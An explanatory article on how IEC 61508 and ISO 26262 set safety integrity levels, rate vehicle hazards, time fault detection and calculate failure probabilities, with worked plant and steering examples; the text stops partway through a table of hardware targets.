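# How ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require independent checks on automated systems, including those that use machine learning

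## What functional safety is, and whether a human must approve automated action

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective or control system working correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts the heating when a pipe gets too hot protects people only if it works at the right moment. Thick insulation around the pipe also protects people, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to act. The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how engineers should achieve functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to road vehicles.

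Neither standard has a general rule that a human must pause or approve an automated system before it acts. Both require checks, including some by people other than the designers, but these people do most of their work before the system goes into service. Many safety functions exist because a human would react too slowly.

### One plant and one car

A chemical plant might feed a reacting liquid into a closed vessel, with an ordinary controller adjusting the feed to keep the pressure steady. If that controller fails, or an operator enters a wrong setting, the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. Engineers therefore add a pressure trip, which consists of a second pressure sensor, a small logic unit and a shut-off valve on the feed line. When the reading passes a fixed limit, the logic unit cuts the current to the valve and a spring pushes it shut, without any human action.

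In IEC 61508's terms, the vessel and its pipework are the equipment under control, meaning the machinery or plant that gives rise to the hazard. Closing the valve at high pressure is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. Equipment is in a safe state when it poses no unreasonable risk, which here means that the vessel receives no more feed. The spring closes the valve whenever the current is missing, so a power cut leads to the same safe state as a trip.

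Electric power steering is harder to make safe by switching it off. A sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and a control unit sets the current in a motor that adds force in the same direction. A fault could make the motor steer by itself. The usual protection compares the motor's output with the driver's input and switches the motor off within a fraction of a second if they disagree. The driver can then still steer through the mechanical column, with more effort. But losing assistance halfway round a tight bend can also be dangerous, and a car with no mechanical column would have no steering left. Unlike a valve, which can stay closed for a week, the steering in a car at motorway speed has to keep working until the car stops.

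"Fail safe" equipment, which enters a harmless state when it breaks, is only part of functional safety. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 called the concept inappropriate for the full range of complexity that the standard covers. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) softened this position by accepting fail-safe designs that meet the relevant clauses, but its requirements are still not based on the concept.

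Equipment of either kind can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance, such as a cracked sensor or a burnt-out transistor. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate from experience with many similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or procedure, and it happens again whenever the same conditions occur. If an engineer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, the trip will miss every dangerous rise in pressure until someone corrects the number. If the steering software miscalculates at one unusual combination of speed and wheel angle, it will do so in every car of that model.

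A second copy of the equipment helps against a burnt-out transistor, but not against a mistake such as a wrong unit of measurement, which both copies will contain. Failures caused by such mistakes are called systematic, and IEC acknowledges that their probability cannot in general be quantified. The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling mistakes, drawn from industrial experience and judgement. A developer who meets all of them may claim that the safety function achieves its numerical failure target. That claim therefore rests partly on measured failure rates and partly on confidence that a disciplined process keeps mistakes out. Independent reviewers check whether that confidence is justified, which is harder when the system uses machine learning.

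### Who writes the standards, and how they relate

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide federation of national committees, publishes IEC 61508 through subcommittee 65A, part of its technical committee for industrial measurement, control and automation. The first edition of the standard appeared in seven parts between 1998 and 2000. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 covers systems and hardware, Part 3 covers software, Part 4 gives definitions, and Parts 5 to 7 offer guidance and examples.

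The safety lifecycle connects them in a sequence of sixteen phases, from the first concept of a plant to its scrapping. In rough outline, engineers working on the pressure trip would first define the equipment and analyse its hazards, such as a burst vessel. They would then specify what must happen (the feed must stop before the pressure reaches a stated value) and how dependably, which IEC 61508 expresses as a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Next they would allocate the work, perhaps giving part of it to the electronic trip and part to a mechanical relief valve. They would design and build the trip only after that, then install it and validate it against the specification. Maintenance staff would test it throughout its working life, and anyone who later wanted to change the pressure limit would have to return to the analysis and show that the change was safe.

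The IEC intended IEC 61508 mainly as a basis for other standards. It is a "basic safety publication", which committees in particular industries use when they write their own standards. Its requirements apply within those standards only where the committees refer to them or include them. Where an industry has no standard, engineers can apply IEC 61508 directly. CENELEC's *EN 61508-4:2001*, the European version of Part 4, already listed IEC 61511 for the process industry, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants as standards based on it.

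ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, and widened it in 2018 to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It has twelve parts and keeps the main ideas of IEC 61508: a lifecycle, a level of rigour that depends on the risk, and separate treatment of random and systematic failures. Other ideas had to change because the trip in a plant is usually a separate device from the ordinary controller, while the unit that provides steering assistance in a car often has to detect its own malfunctions as well. ISO 26262 therefore starts from the whole vehicle function, which it calls the item, and replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D.

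ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but not the "nominal performance" of a system, according to the draft of Part 7 for the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles*. If a lane-keeping camera works exactly as specified but cannot make out worn road markings, the resulting danger falls outside the standard because nothing has malfunctioned.

### Voluntary texts, and where their force comes from

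Neither standard is a law. IEC says its publications "have the form of recommendations for international use", and separate companies, not IEC, certify compliance with them. Gofore (2025), a Finnish software consultancy, says third-party assessments by organisations such as the German TÜV inspection companies are frequent.

When a technical standard is "harmonised" with a European directive, authorities presume that a product built to it is lawful. *Functional safety*, by the automation company Pilz, discusses this status for the machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1 under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. IEC 61508 shows no such link in the Estonian standards body's entry for Part 4, EVS's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which lists "None" under directives or regulations.

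In practice, the pressure to comply comes from contracts, type approval and liability law. Contracts are the most direct. A refinery can order a trip system of a stated SIL, and a carmaker can require its steering supplier to deliver ISO 26262 evidence along with the parts. A supplier who then ignores the standard is in breach of contract, even if no law requires compliance. Europe and many other places also require type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer has to show that electronic systems such as steering remain safe when faults occur, and work done under ISO 26262 is an obvious way to show it. The United States has no type approval for cars (manufacturers certify their own), so contracts and liability law matter more there. After an accident, a court may look to recognised standards when it judges whether a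 manufacturer took reasonable care. Compliance does not guarantee a successful defence, but a company that departed from the standard will have to explain why.

### Four kinds of check

"Independent check" can mean at least four things in functional safety, and much confusion about human approval comes from mixing them up.

Automatic fault detection uses equipment to test equipment. The steering control unit compares two sensor signals many times a second and treats the measurement as faulty if they disagree. Independent channels are separate sets of equipment that can each do the same job. With two pressure sensors and two valves in a row on the feed line, either valve can stop the flow even if the other sticks. This protection differs from fault detection because one channel can work without detecting a fault in the other, though designers often combine the two.

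Independent reviewers are people who examine the hazard analysis, the design and the test results. They must have enough distance from the project to say that the work is inadequate. They never see the individual events the system responds to during operation, such as a rise in pressure or a bend in the road. Most people use "human in the loop" to mean human intervention during operation, such as an operator responding to an alarm or a driver holding the wheel against a faulty motor.

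| Kind of check | When it happens | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fault detection | During operation | Mandatory to a degree that depends on the SIL and the hardware design | Mandatory to a degree that rises with the ASIL |
| Independent channels | During operation | Mandatory for some combinations of SIL and hardware, otherwise a design choice | A design choice, with proof of sufficient independence if the developer relies on it |
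| Independent reviewers | Mostly before release | Mandatory, with more independence at higher levels | Mandatory for key safety documents and judgements, with more independence at higher levels |
| Human intervention | During operation | No general duty; it counts where the safety design relies on it | No general duty; the driver's ability to avoid harm affects the ASIL |

Humans can still have a role where the bottom row lists "no general duty". Under IEC 61508, a person can form part of a safety-related system. For example, a designer may rely on an operator to close a hand valve within twenty minutes of an alarm, but must justify doing so. IEC notes, however, that the 2010 edition does not consider the related human-factors requirements in detail. IEC's draft of the third edition (2025) states that any safety strategy shall consider the influence of humans on functional safety, but its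 binding requirements on human factors stay within the hazard and risk analysis. An approval step could still follow from a law, a company's own rules or the analysis of a particular hazard.

A general rule that humans must approve automated actions would often do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pressure trip fails on one demand in a thousand and an operator under stress fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the trip may act only after the operator approves, both must succeed, so the chance of failure is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9), or about one in ten, which is roughly a hundred times worse than the trip alone. If instead the trip acts alone and the operator stands by with a hand valve, the vessel is in danger only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. This second figure holds only if the two failures are independent and the operator has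 time to act, which is a lot to assume. The same reasoning applies beyond these numbers, so requiring human approval before an emergency action usually reduces safety, although a human can add safety as an extra barrier.

Many plants do, however, require an operator to inspect the vessel and reset the trip by hand before the feed resumes. The equipment is already in its safe state at that point, so a delay reduces production but endangers no one.

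### Which editions apply now

The second edition of IEC 61508, from April 2010, is still the published one, but a third is close. IEC circulated a draft for vote in February 2025 and registered the final text of Part 2 for formal approval on 29 May 2026. The last vote closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue entry for Part 1, IEC's final draft of the third edition (2026), was then listed as "in development" at the stage "close of voting". Approval has a separate stage code, so the entry does not show whether the draft passed, and no result or published text had appeared by mid-November. The draft is dated 2026, but *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, a British-based industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The same page misdates the 2025 draft to early 2026, so its forecast is a rough guide at best.

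The new edition would directly affect three of the four kinds of check. Part 1 adds requirements on how independent the people who carry out verification, validation, audit and assessment must be. It also clarifies how the standard treats human factors and which forms of artificial intelligence it covers. In Part 2, IEC lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and on common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several channels.

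For road vehicles, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 applies. Omnex, a training and consulting firm, expects a second draft of the third edition in late 2026, the formal enquiry draft at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, according to its *Automotive Standards Update*. ISO's page for Part 7 gives no publication date. In June 2026 it listed a working draft whose comment period had closed, an early stage that is consistent with publication in 2028 but does not confirm it. Publication would not reopen the approval of existing cars. The draft exempts systems already in production or development on the publication date, and applies the new text to later alterations of them only as far as each alteration makes necessary.

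## How the required level of safety is set, and how a driver's reaction counts

Both standards begin with an analysis of the hazard, which determines how dependable the safety function must be. A pressure trip on a reactor full of toxic liquid, for example, must be more dependable than one on a small water heater. Under IEC 61508, engineers work out how much protection must reduce the frequency of an accident. Under ISO 26262, they rate how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm.

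### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The IEC 61508 analysis starts with the plant as it would be without the safety function. In a typical workshop, people who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section. They ask what would happen if the pressure were too high or the flow reversed, and estimate how often each dangerous event would occur. Then they compare that frequency with the highest one they are prepared to tolerate:

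risk reduction factor = frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

Mary Ann Lundteigen (2026), in the lecture text *Functional Safety*, illustrates this with a tank whose pressure would exceed the design limit once in five years. The owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so protection must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. If a pressure trip is the only protection, it may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If there is also a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in 20, the trip may fail one time in 100, because 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 if the two fail independently. A failure probability of 1/100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level. The SIL therefore depends on the plant's other protection as well as on the hazard.

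Several causes can lead to the same accident. Layer of protection analysis, a method common in the process industry, multiplies the frequency of each cause by the failure probabilities of the protections against it, then adds the results. In another of Lundteigen's examples, the planned protections left one accident in 833 years, against a limit of one in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a one-in-twenty chance of failure reduced this to one in 16,667 years, and that function needed only SIL 1. The ordinary control system may count for at most a tenfold reduction in accident frequency. An operator's response to an alarm can also count, under conditions described in a later section.

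Authorities, companies or society at large decide the tolerable frequency, which the standard leaves open, and their limits differ. The offshore oil industry often accepts the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause the loss. The standard also does not specify the SIL of any particular function. Part 5 offers quantitative and qualitative methods for finding it and leaves the choice to the sector and the circumstances, so two competent companies can assign different SILs to the same trip. The coming third edition of Part 5 lists no technical changes beyond updated references and alignment with the other parts.

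### What each level demands

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A low-demand function, like most pressure trips, has to act about once a year or less. A high-demand function has to act more often, and a continuous one is part of normal operation, as steering is in a car. A continuous function has no separate demands to count, so its target is a failure rate per hour. The two columns match because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If a demand comes once a year and the function fails on one demand in 100,000, it fails to prevent the hazardous event about once in 100,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

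Engineers may not claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ on demand, or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, for any single safety-related system, even one with several channels. IEC explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can achieve at present, and that simpler systems may do better. Channels may share mistakes, which have no measurable rate, so an engineer cannot justify a lower figure just by adding channels and multiplying their small failure probabilities. Testing could not justify one either, because showing with 95% confidence that a unit fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

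A plant that needs more protection must add a separate system or change the process. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out even SIL 4 because they consider such a function unrealistic to build and operate. Railway signalling relies on many SIL 4 functions because few other systems could provide part of the risk reduction.

IEC 61508 also sets requirements for hardware, software, tools and procedures that get stricter with each higher SIL, because a failure probability alone gives engineers little guidance on how to write software or organise maintenance.

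### Three ratings for a vehicle hazard

ISO 26262 replaces this calculation with a lookup table. Analysts assume that the malfunction has already happened, which *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems* (Frese, Hatebur and Aryus) calls a "thought experiment". They also ignore any safety mechanisms inside the item, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) points out. Otherwise a safety mechanism could lower the ASIL that determines how well engineers must build it.

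The analysts then combine the malfunction with a driving situation, such as full braking on a busy motorway, and rate this "hazardous event" on three scales. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, give the classes from the 2011 edition:

| Class | Severity (S): possible injuries | Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Controllability (C): who can usually avoid the harm |
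|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers or other road users |
| 2 | Severe, possibly life-threatening | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Less than 90% |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

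Exposure measures how often a driving situation occurs, regardless of how often the fault occurs. For a brake failure on a busy motorway, analysts estimate how often people drive on busy motorways. The ASIL then determines how rigorously developers must guard against the failure.

*Development of a Collision Avoidance Truck System from a Functional Safety Perspective* (Gradin and Ortman, 2011) defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specific harm by reacting in time, possibly with help from measures outside the item. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the driver as an average one with standard training and in suitable condition, which excludes a driver who has fallen asleep.

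The three ratings together give the ASIL:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

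An event rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL. For all other events, the result in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, which means that the event needs no ASIL and ordinary quality management suffices.

For an event that already has an ASIL, one more class on any scale therefore raises the ASIL by one level, up to D. In rough terms, the controllability classes mean that no more than one person in a hundred fails to avoid the harm at C1, no more than one in ten at C2, and possibly everyone at C3. Much like the relief valve on Lundteigen's tank, the driver is another layer of protection that reduces what the electronics must achieve. The comparison is loose, however, because ISO 26262 gives no conversion between ASILs and SILs.

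Each hazardous event with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, such as "the brakes shall not apply fully without a request", and the ASIL then applies to that goal and to the design that must meet it. Higher levels require more work. In software testing, for example, the standard recommends deliberately injecting faults at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at D, as Khastgir and colleagues show.

### Two hazards, with only controllability changed

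Suppose a car's brakes apply fully at 120 km/h on a busy motorway, although nobody has touched the pedal. This example assumes S3 because a collision at that speed can kill, and E4 because many people drive on motorways almost every day. The outcome depends mostly on the driver behind. If that driver is also travelling at 120 km/h and takes a second to react, their car covers 33 metres before it starts to brake. Even if it then brakes as hard as the car in front, it needs a gap of at least 33 metres, and many drivers keep a shorter one. Probably fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid the collision, which means C3. Together, S3, E4 and C3 give ASIL D.

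Suppose a driver is turning out of a parking space at 10 km/h when the steering assistance fails. The wheel becomes hard to turn and the car runs wide. Khastgir and colleagues drew up trial rules for severity, under which hitting a walking pedestrian at less than 11 km/h rates S1. Low-speed turns occur on almost every drive, so exposure is E4. Nearly every driver can turn the wheel harder or brake, which suggests C1 and a result of QM.

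| Hazardous event (assumed ratings) | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended full braking on a motorway (S3, E4) | B | C | D |
| Loss of steering assistance at low speed (S1, E4) | QM | A | B |

The electronics are the same across each row, but the required safety level is lower when people can be relied on to avoid harm. For example, if a carmaker could show that 99% of people would avoid the motorway collision, it could develop the braking function to ASIL B instead of D.

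Without an attentive driver, analysts usually have to choose C3, which raises the required level of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) places this change at level 3 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, where the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver need not watch the road but must take over on request. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some kinds of unwanted braking and self-steering as examples of ASIL D, and likewise expects some systems to move to higher ASILs as drivers become less available.

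In the parking example, the steering function's rating would rise from QM to ASIL B. That understates the change, because a driverless car might have no steering left, and analysts would then have to rate a different and probably more severe event.

The motorway example stays at ASIL D because it was already rated C3. C3 is the highest rating on the scale, so a hazard that 80% of drivers could handle is rated the same as one that nobody could. Hazards in a driverless vehicle aren't always rated C3, because pedestrians or other drivers may still be able to get out of the way.

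In industrial practice, the technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* also includes a parameter for the probability that people avoid or limit harm. Under ISO 26262, though, analysts must rate controllability for every hazardous event they classify, so an assumption about human behaviour affects the whole design.

### How far analysts disagree

Everything above depends on the ratings, and experts can differ widely on them. Khastgir and colleagues asked twelve people with experience in automotive functional safety to rate two hazardous events. The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event it ran into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked without reason. Three groups of four discussed both events in four rounds of 25 minutes, with some members changing groups after the first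 and third rounds.

In the first round, the three groups rated the collision ASIL A, B and C, and the braking QM, A and B. In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, the second-strictest level, while the third rated it QM, meaning that it needed none of ISO 26262's safety requirements.

The researchers then gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability, based on measures such as speed and time to collision. They expected the ratings to converge, but in the third round all three groups disagreed again on both events. In the last round all three rated the braking ASIL A, while their collision ratings still differed by up to two levels. The agreement on braking was partly luck, because one group had rated severity S2 and the others S1, so their other ratings must have differed in a way that offset the difference in severity.

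Exposure ratings also varied, although the researchers had thought E4 so obvious that they wrote no rules for it. The scale itself may be one reason. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up, and that the border between "a few times a year" and "once a month or more" is unclear. The German car industry association has published a catalogue of exposure ratings for common situations, which should help.

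The workshop was small, and its participants knew little about the vehicle, an unusual one that the 2011 standard was not written for. The workshop's results show that experts can disagree by three levels, but not that they usually do.

Results from a much larger data set are more reassuring. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases of unintended drive force from industrial projects. Two functional safety engineers, trained beforehand on the same definitions and difficult examples, reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest. The two engineers were reviewing existing analyses of a single kind of malfunction, which is easier than starting from nothing, and the 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings. Shared training still seems to help considerably, but agreement doesn't show that a rating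 is right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the rating. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, three worked examples per case. The best scores were 0.261 for the ASIL and 0.216 for controllability, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of ASIL A to C cases that they rated QM, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may be out of date.

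Khastgir and colleagues note that the cost of higher levels always pushes the industry towards lower ones. ISO 26262 requires analysts who are in reasonable doubt to choose the higher class, but this counters the pressure only if they admit to the doubt.

### Whether anyone tests the driver's reaction

The percentages used for C1 and C2 are often not measured. Analysts rate controllability in the concept phase, when there may be no car to test, so they may estimate what a driver would do. Khastgir and colleagues criticize the 2011 standard for giving no objective criteria for the classes. They found that the 2015 edition of SAE J2980, an American guide to ASIL ratings, had a table for severity but no guidance on controllability. If an estimate is too optimistic, the ASIL will be too low, and careful work to meet that ASIL won't reveal the mistake.

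The usual reply is that the early rating is an assumption the carmaker must confirm later. Frese and colleagues describe a procedure for this, in which analysts write down what they expect the driver to do, for example "the driver brakes when the steering becomes heavy". Engineers turn that sentence into a safety requirement with its own acceptance criteria and check it along with the technical requirements. If drivers in a trial don't react as expected, the carmaker has to raise the controllability class or change the design.

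This is a good answer where companies run the trials, but the paper does not show how many companies follow its method. Companies can also use cheaper checks, such as asking experts to judge situations in a driving simulator. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) compared 15 experts with 49 ordinary people in seven scenarios of partly automated driving.

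A carmaker can support a C2 rating with a modest trial. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avoid the harm takes 29 randomly chosen drivers, all of whom succeed. Showing the same for 99%, as a C1 rating requires, takes 299 drivers without a single failure, and the carmaker would have to repeat the trial for each hazardous event it wants to rate C1. A C1 rating will therefore usually depend partly on argument.

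## Detecting faults and reaching a safe state in time

When drivers cannot avoid harm, the equipment has to detect its own faults and reach a safe state before anyone gets hurt. In a moving car, this often has to happen in less than a second.

### One steering fault, in milliseconds

ISO 26262 calls the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, as Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain. Engineers work it out as if no safety mechanism acted. Two shorter intervals then have to fit inside it. The detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and the reaction time runs from detection until the system reaches a safe state, or a temporary mode that keeps the car safe until it can:

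detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detecting a fault can take longer than the fixed interval between self-tests. ISO notes that a design may require several failed tests before it reacts. Suppose a test runs every 2 milliseconds and the control unit reacts after three consecutive failures. A fault that occurs just after one test then takes 6 milliseconds to detect. Requiring several failures prevents a moment of electrical noise from switching off the steering, which would itself be dangerous.

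Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, worked out these times for a prototype in which a motor steers and no driver is ready to help. They assumed that the motor stops in the middle of a bend, after which the tyres pull the wheels straight and the car crosses the lane marking. On the tightest motorway bend they considered, which has a radius of 88 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h crosses the marking 0.74 seconds after the motor stops. The car needs about half a second to settle once steering returns, so the steering has to be working again within 240 milliseconds.

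| Time after the fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The main steering computer fails |
| 10 ms at most | The control unit has detected the failure and a second computer is steering |
| 240 ms | Last moment at which restored steering could still keep the car in its lane |
| 740 ms | Without steering, the car crosses the lane marking |

Even a person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to react. If the second computer needed human approval, that reaction time alone would use up the 240 milliseconds, before the person had read what they were approving.

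The calculation was cautious, because it assumed that the wheels straighten instantly. In a simulator, the same car took 1.03 seconds to leave its lane. That would allow about half a second to restore the steering, which is still too short for anyone to judge whether a computer has really failed. The calculation and the simulation differed more in a sharp turn at 20 km/h, where the calculated time was 0.59 seconds and the simulated time was 1.23 seconds.

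The end of the interval is harder to determine than the start. Kaihara and colleagues end it when the car touches the lane marking, although crossing the marking on an empty road may harm nobody. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes ISO 26262 for giving very little guidance on how to find and divide the interval. Jones and colleagues say engineers can record the time of a fault exactly but judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on measures such as distance, speed and visibility, and count the event as started when the score passes a threshold. This makes measurements repeatable, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

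### Timing in a plant

IEC 61508's counterpart is the process safety time, the time from a failure in the plant or its ordinary controller to the deadline for completing the protective action. For example, if a feed controller fails, the vessel might burst 40 seconds later. If the pressure takes 25 seconds to reach the trip limit, the sensor, logic unit and valve together have less than 15 seconds to respond. A valve that takes 20 seconds to close would be too slow to prevent the burst, however reliable it is.

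Those times concern a fault in the plant, but the safety equipment can also develop faults. The diagnostic test interval is the time between automatic tests for faults in that equipment. The maximum interval allowed depends on how often the plant needs the safety function.

A fault in a continuous function can cause harm immediately. If there is no spare channel, developers may count a self-test only when the test interval plus the time to reach a safe state is shorter than the process safety time. For a high-demand function, they may also count a self-test that runs at least 100 times as often as demands occur.

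A fault in a low-demand pressure trip does no harm until the pressure next rises, perhaps months later, so an hourly self-test may be enough if staff repair the trip within the time assumed in the reliability calculation and keep the plant safe by other means until then. If they can't do both, they have to bring the plant to its safe state.

### What self-tests find

Many self-tests compare two things that should match. ISO describes a system with two temperature sensors that treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and moves to a safe state. In another ISO example, two processors run in step and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. A watchdog, by contrast, is a timer that restarts or shuts down a computer unless the program resets it regularly, so it detects a frozen program. Comparisons miss faults if both sensors drift together or both processors make the same error,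 which the next section covers.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect. If a pressure trip has five dangerous failures per million hours and self-tests detect four of them, its diagnostic coverage is 80%, and one dangerous failure per million hours remains undetected.

IEC 61508 also uses the safe failure fraction, which gives credit for failures that lead to the safe state by themselves:

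safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ (safe failures + all dangerous failures)

If the same trip has five safe failures per million hours, such as a broken wire that closes the valve unnecessarily, the fraction is (5 + 4) ÷ (5 + 5), or 90%. This example treats the trip as one unit, but in practice engineers calculate the fraction separately for the sensor, logic unit and valve, and the weakest of them limits the whole function.

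The fraction then limits the SIL that a developer may claim, together with the hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults the hardware can have and still perform the safety function. These are the limits in the 2010 edition for complex parts, such as microprocessors, whose ways of failing engineers cannot fully list:

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no fault | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
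|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

For simple parts with well-understood failures, most of the limits are one level higher.

The safe failure fraction is flawed because it can fall when a design improves. If better wiring removed all five safe failures from the trip, the fraction would fall from 90% to 80%, and the highest permitted claim would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Yet the trip would be no more likely to fail dangerously, and it would interrupt production less often. The standard offers another route that does not use the fraction and instead sets a minimum fault tolerance for each SIL, which Lundteigen sums up as applying rules of thumb. Developers need good failure data from the field to use this route.

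### Proof tests and the single-channel calculation

Self-tests miss one dangerous failure per million hours, which could be a valve that has stuck open. Nobody will know about it until the pressure rises or somebody tries the valve. Plants therefore carry out periodic proof tests, in which staff raise or simulate the pressure, check that the whole trip works and repair whatever has failed.

The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) follows from the rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, and the time between proof tests, T. Just after a successful test, the probability that the trip has failed is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises in an almost straight line from 0 to λT, and its average is half the final value:

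PFD = λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours, and the PFD is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is within the SIL 2 range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The trip would fail on roughly one demand in 230. On the last day before the test, the probability of failure is twice the average.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the level:

| Variation on the same trip | Average PFD | SIL range |
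|---|---|---|
| Yearly proof test | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Yearly proof test, no self-tests (λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶) | 2.2 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| Proof test every three years | 1.3 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| Monthly proof test | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Yearly proof test that misses 10% of failures, full overhaul every ten years | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

In the last row, the failures that the test misses accumulate for ten years instead of one, so a small gap in the test nearly doubles the PFD. Such a gap can occur if staff check that the valve moves but not that it closes tightly.

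Monthly testing would not earn this trip SIL 3. With a safe failure fraction of 90% and no spare channel, it is limited to SIL 2 by the earlier table if its parts are complex. Frequent tests also wear the valve, temporarily disable the trip and give staff more chances to leave something switched off.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, and that rate is an estimate. Lundteigen describes how plants should collect failure data during operation and test more often, or replace equipment, if the results are worse than expected. The formula also applies only to a single channel; two channels need a different calculation that includes shared causes of failure.

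### ISO 26262's hardware targets

Car owners don't proof-test their steering, so the car has to run most tests itself, some at each start. ISO 26262 uses three metrics to assess the hardware.

Some faults can violate a safety goal by themselves. For example, a failed transistor might make the steering motor turn when there is no circuit to stop it, or in a way that the existing protection misses. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related hardware's total failure rate that comes from all other faults.

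The latent fault metric concerns faults that stay hidden and do harm only in combination with another fault. For example, if the circuit that should switch off a runaway motor breaks, the car still drives normally, and the driver has no reason to suspect a problem until the motor control fails too. The metric excludes single-point faults and measures the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that do not stay hidden.

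The third number is the average hourly rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
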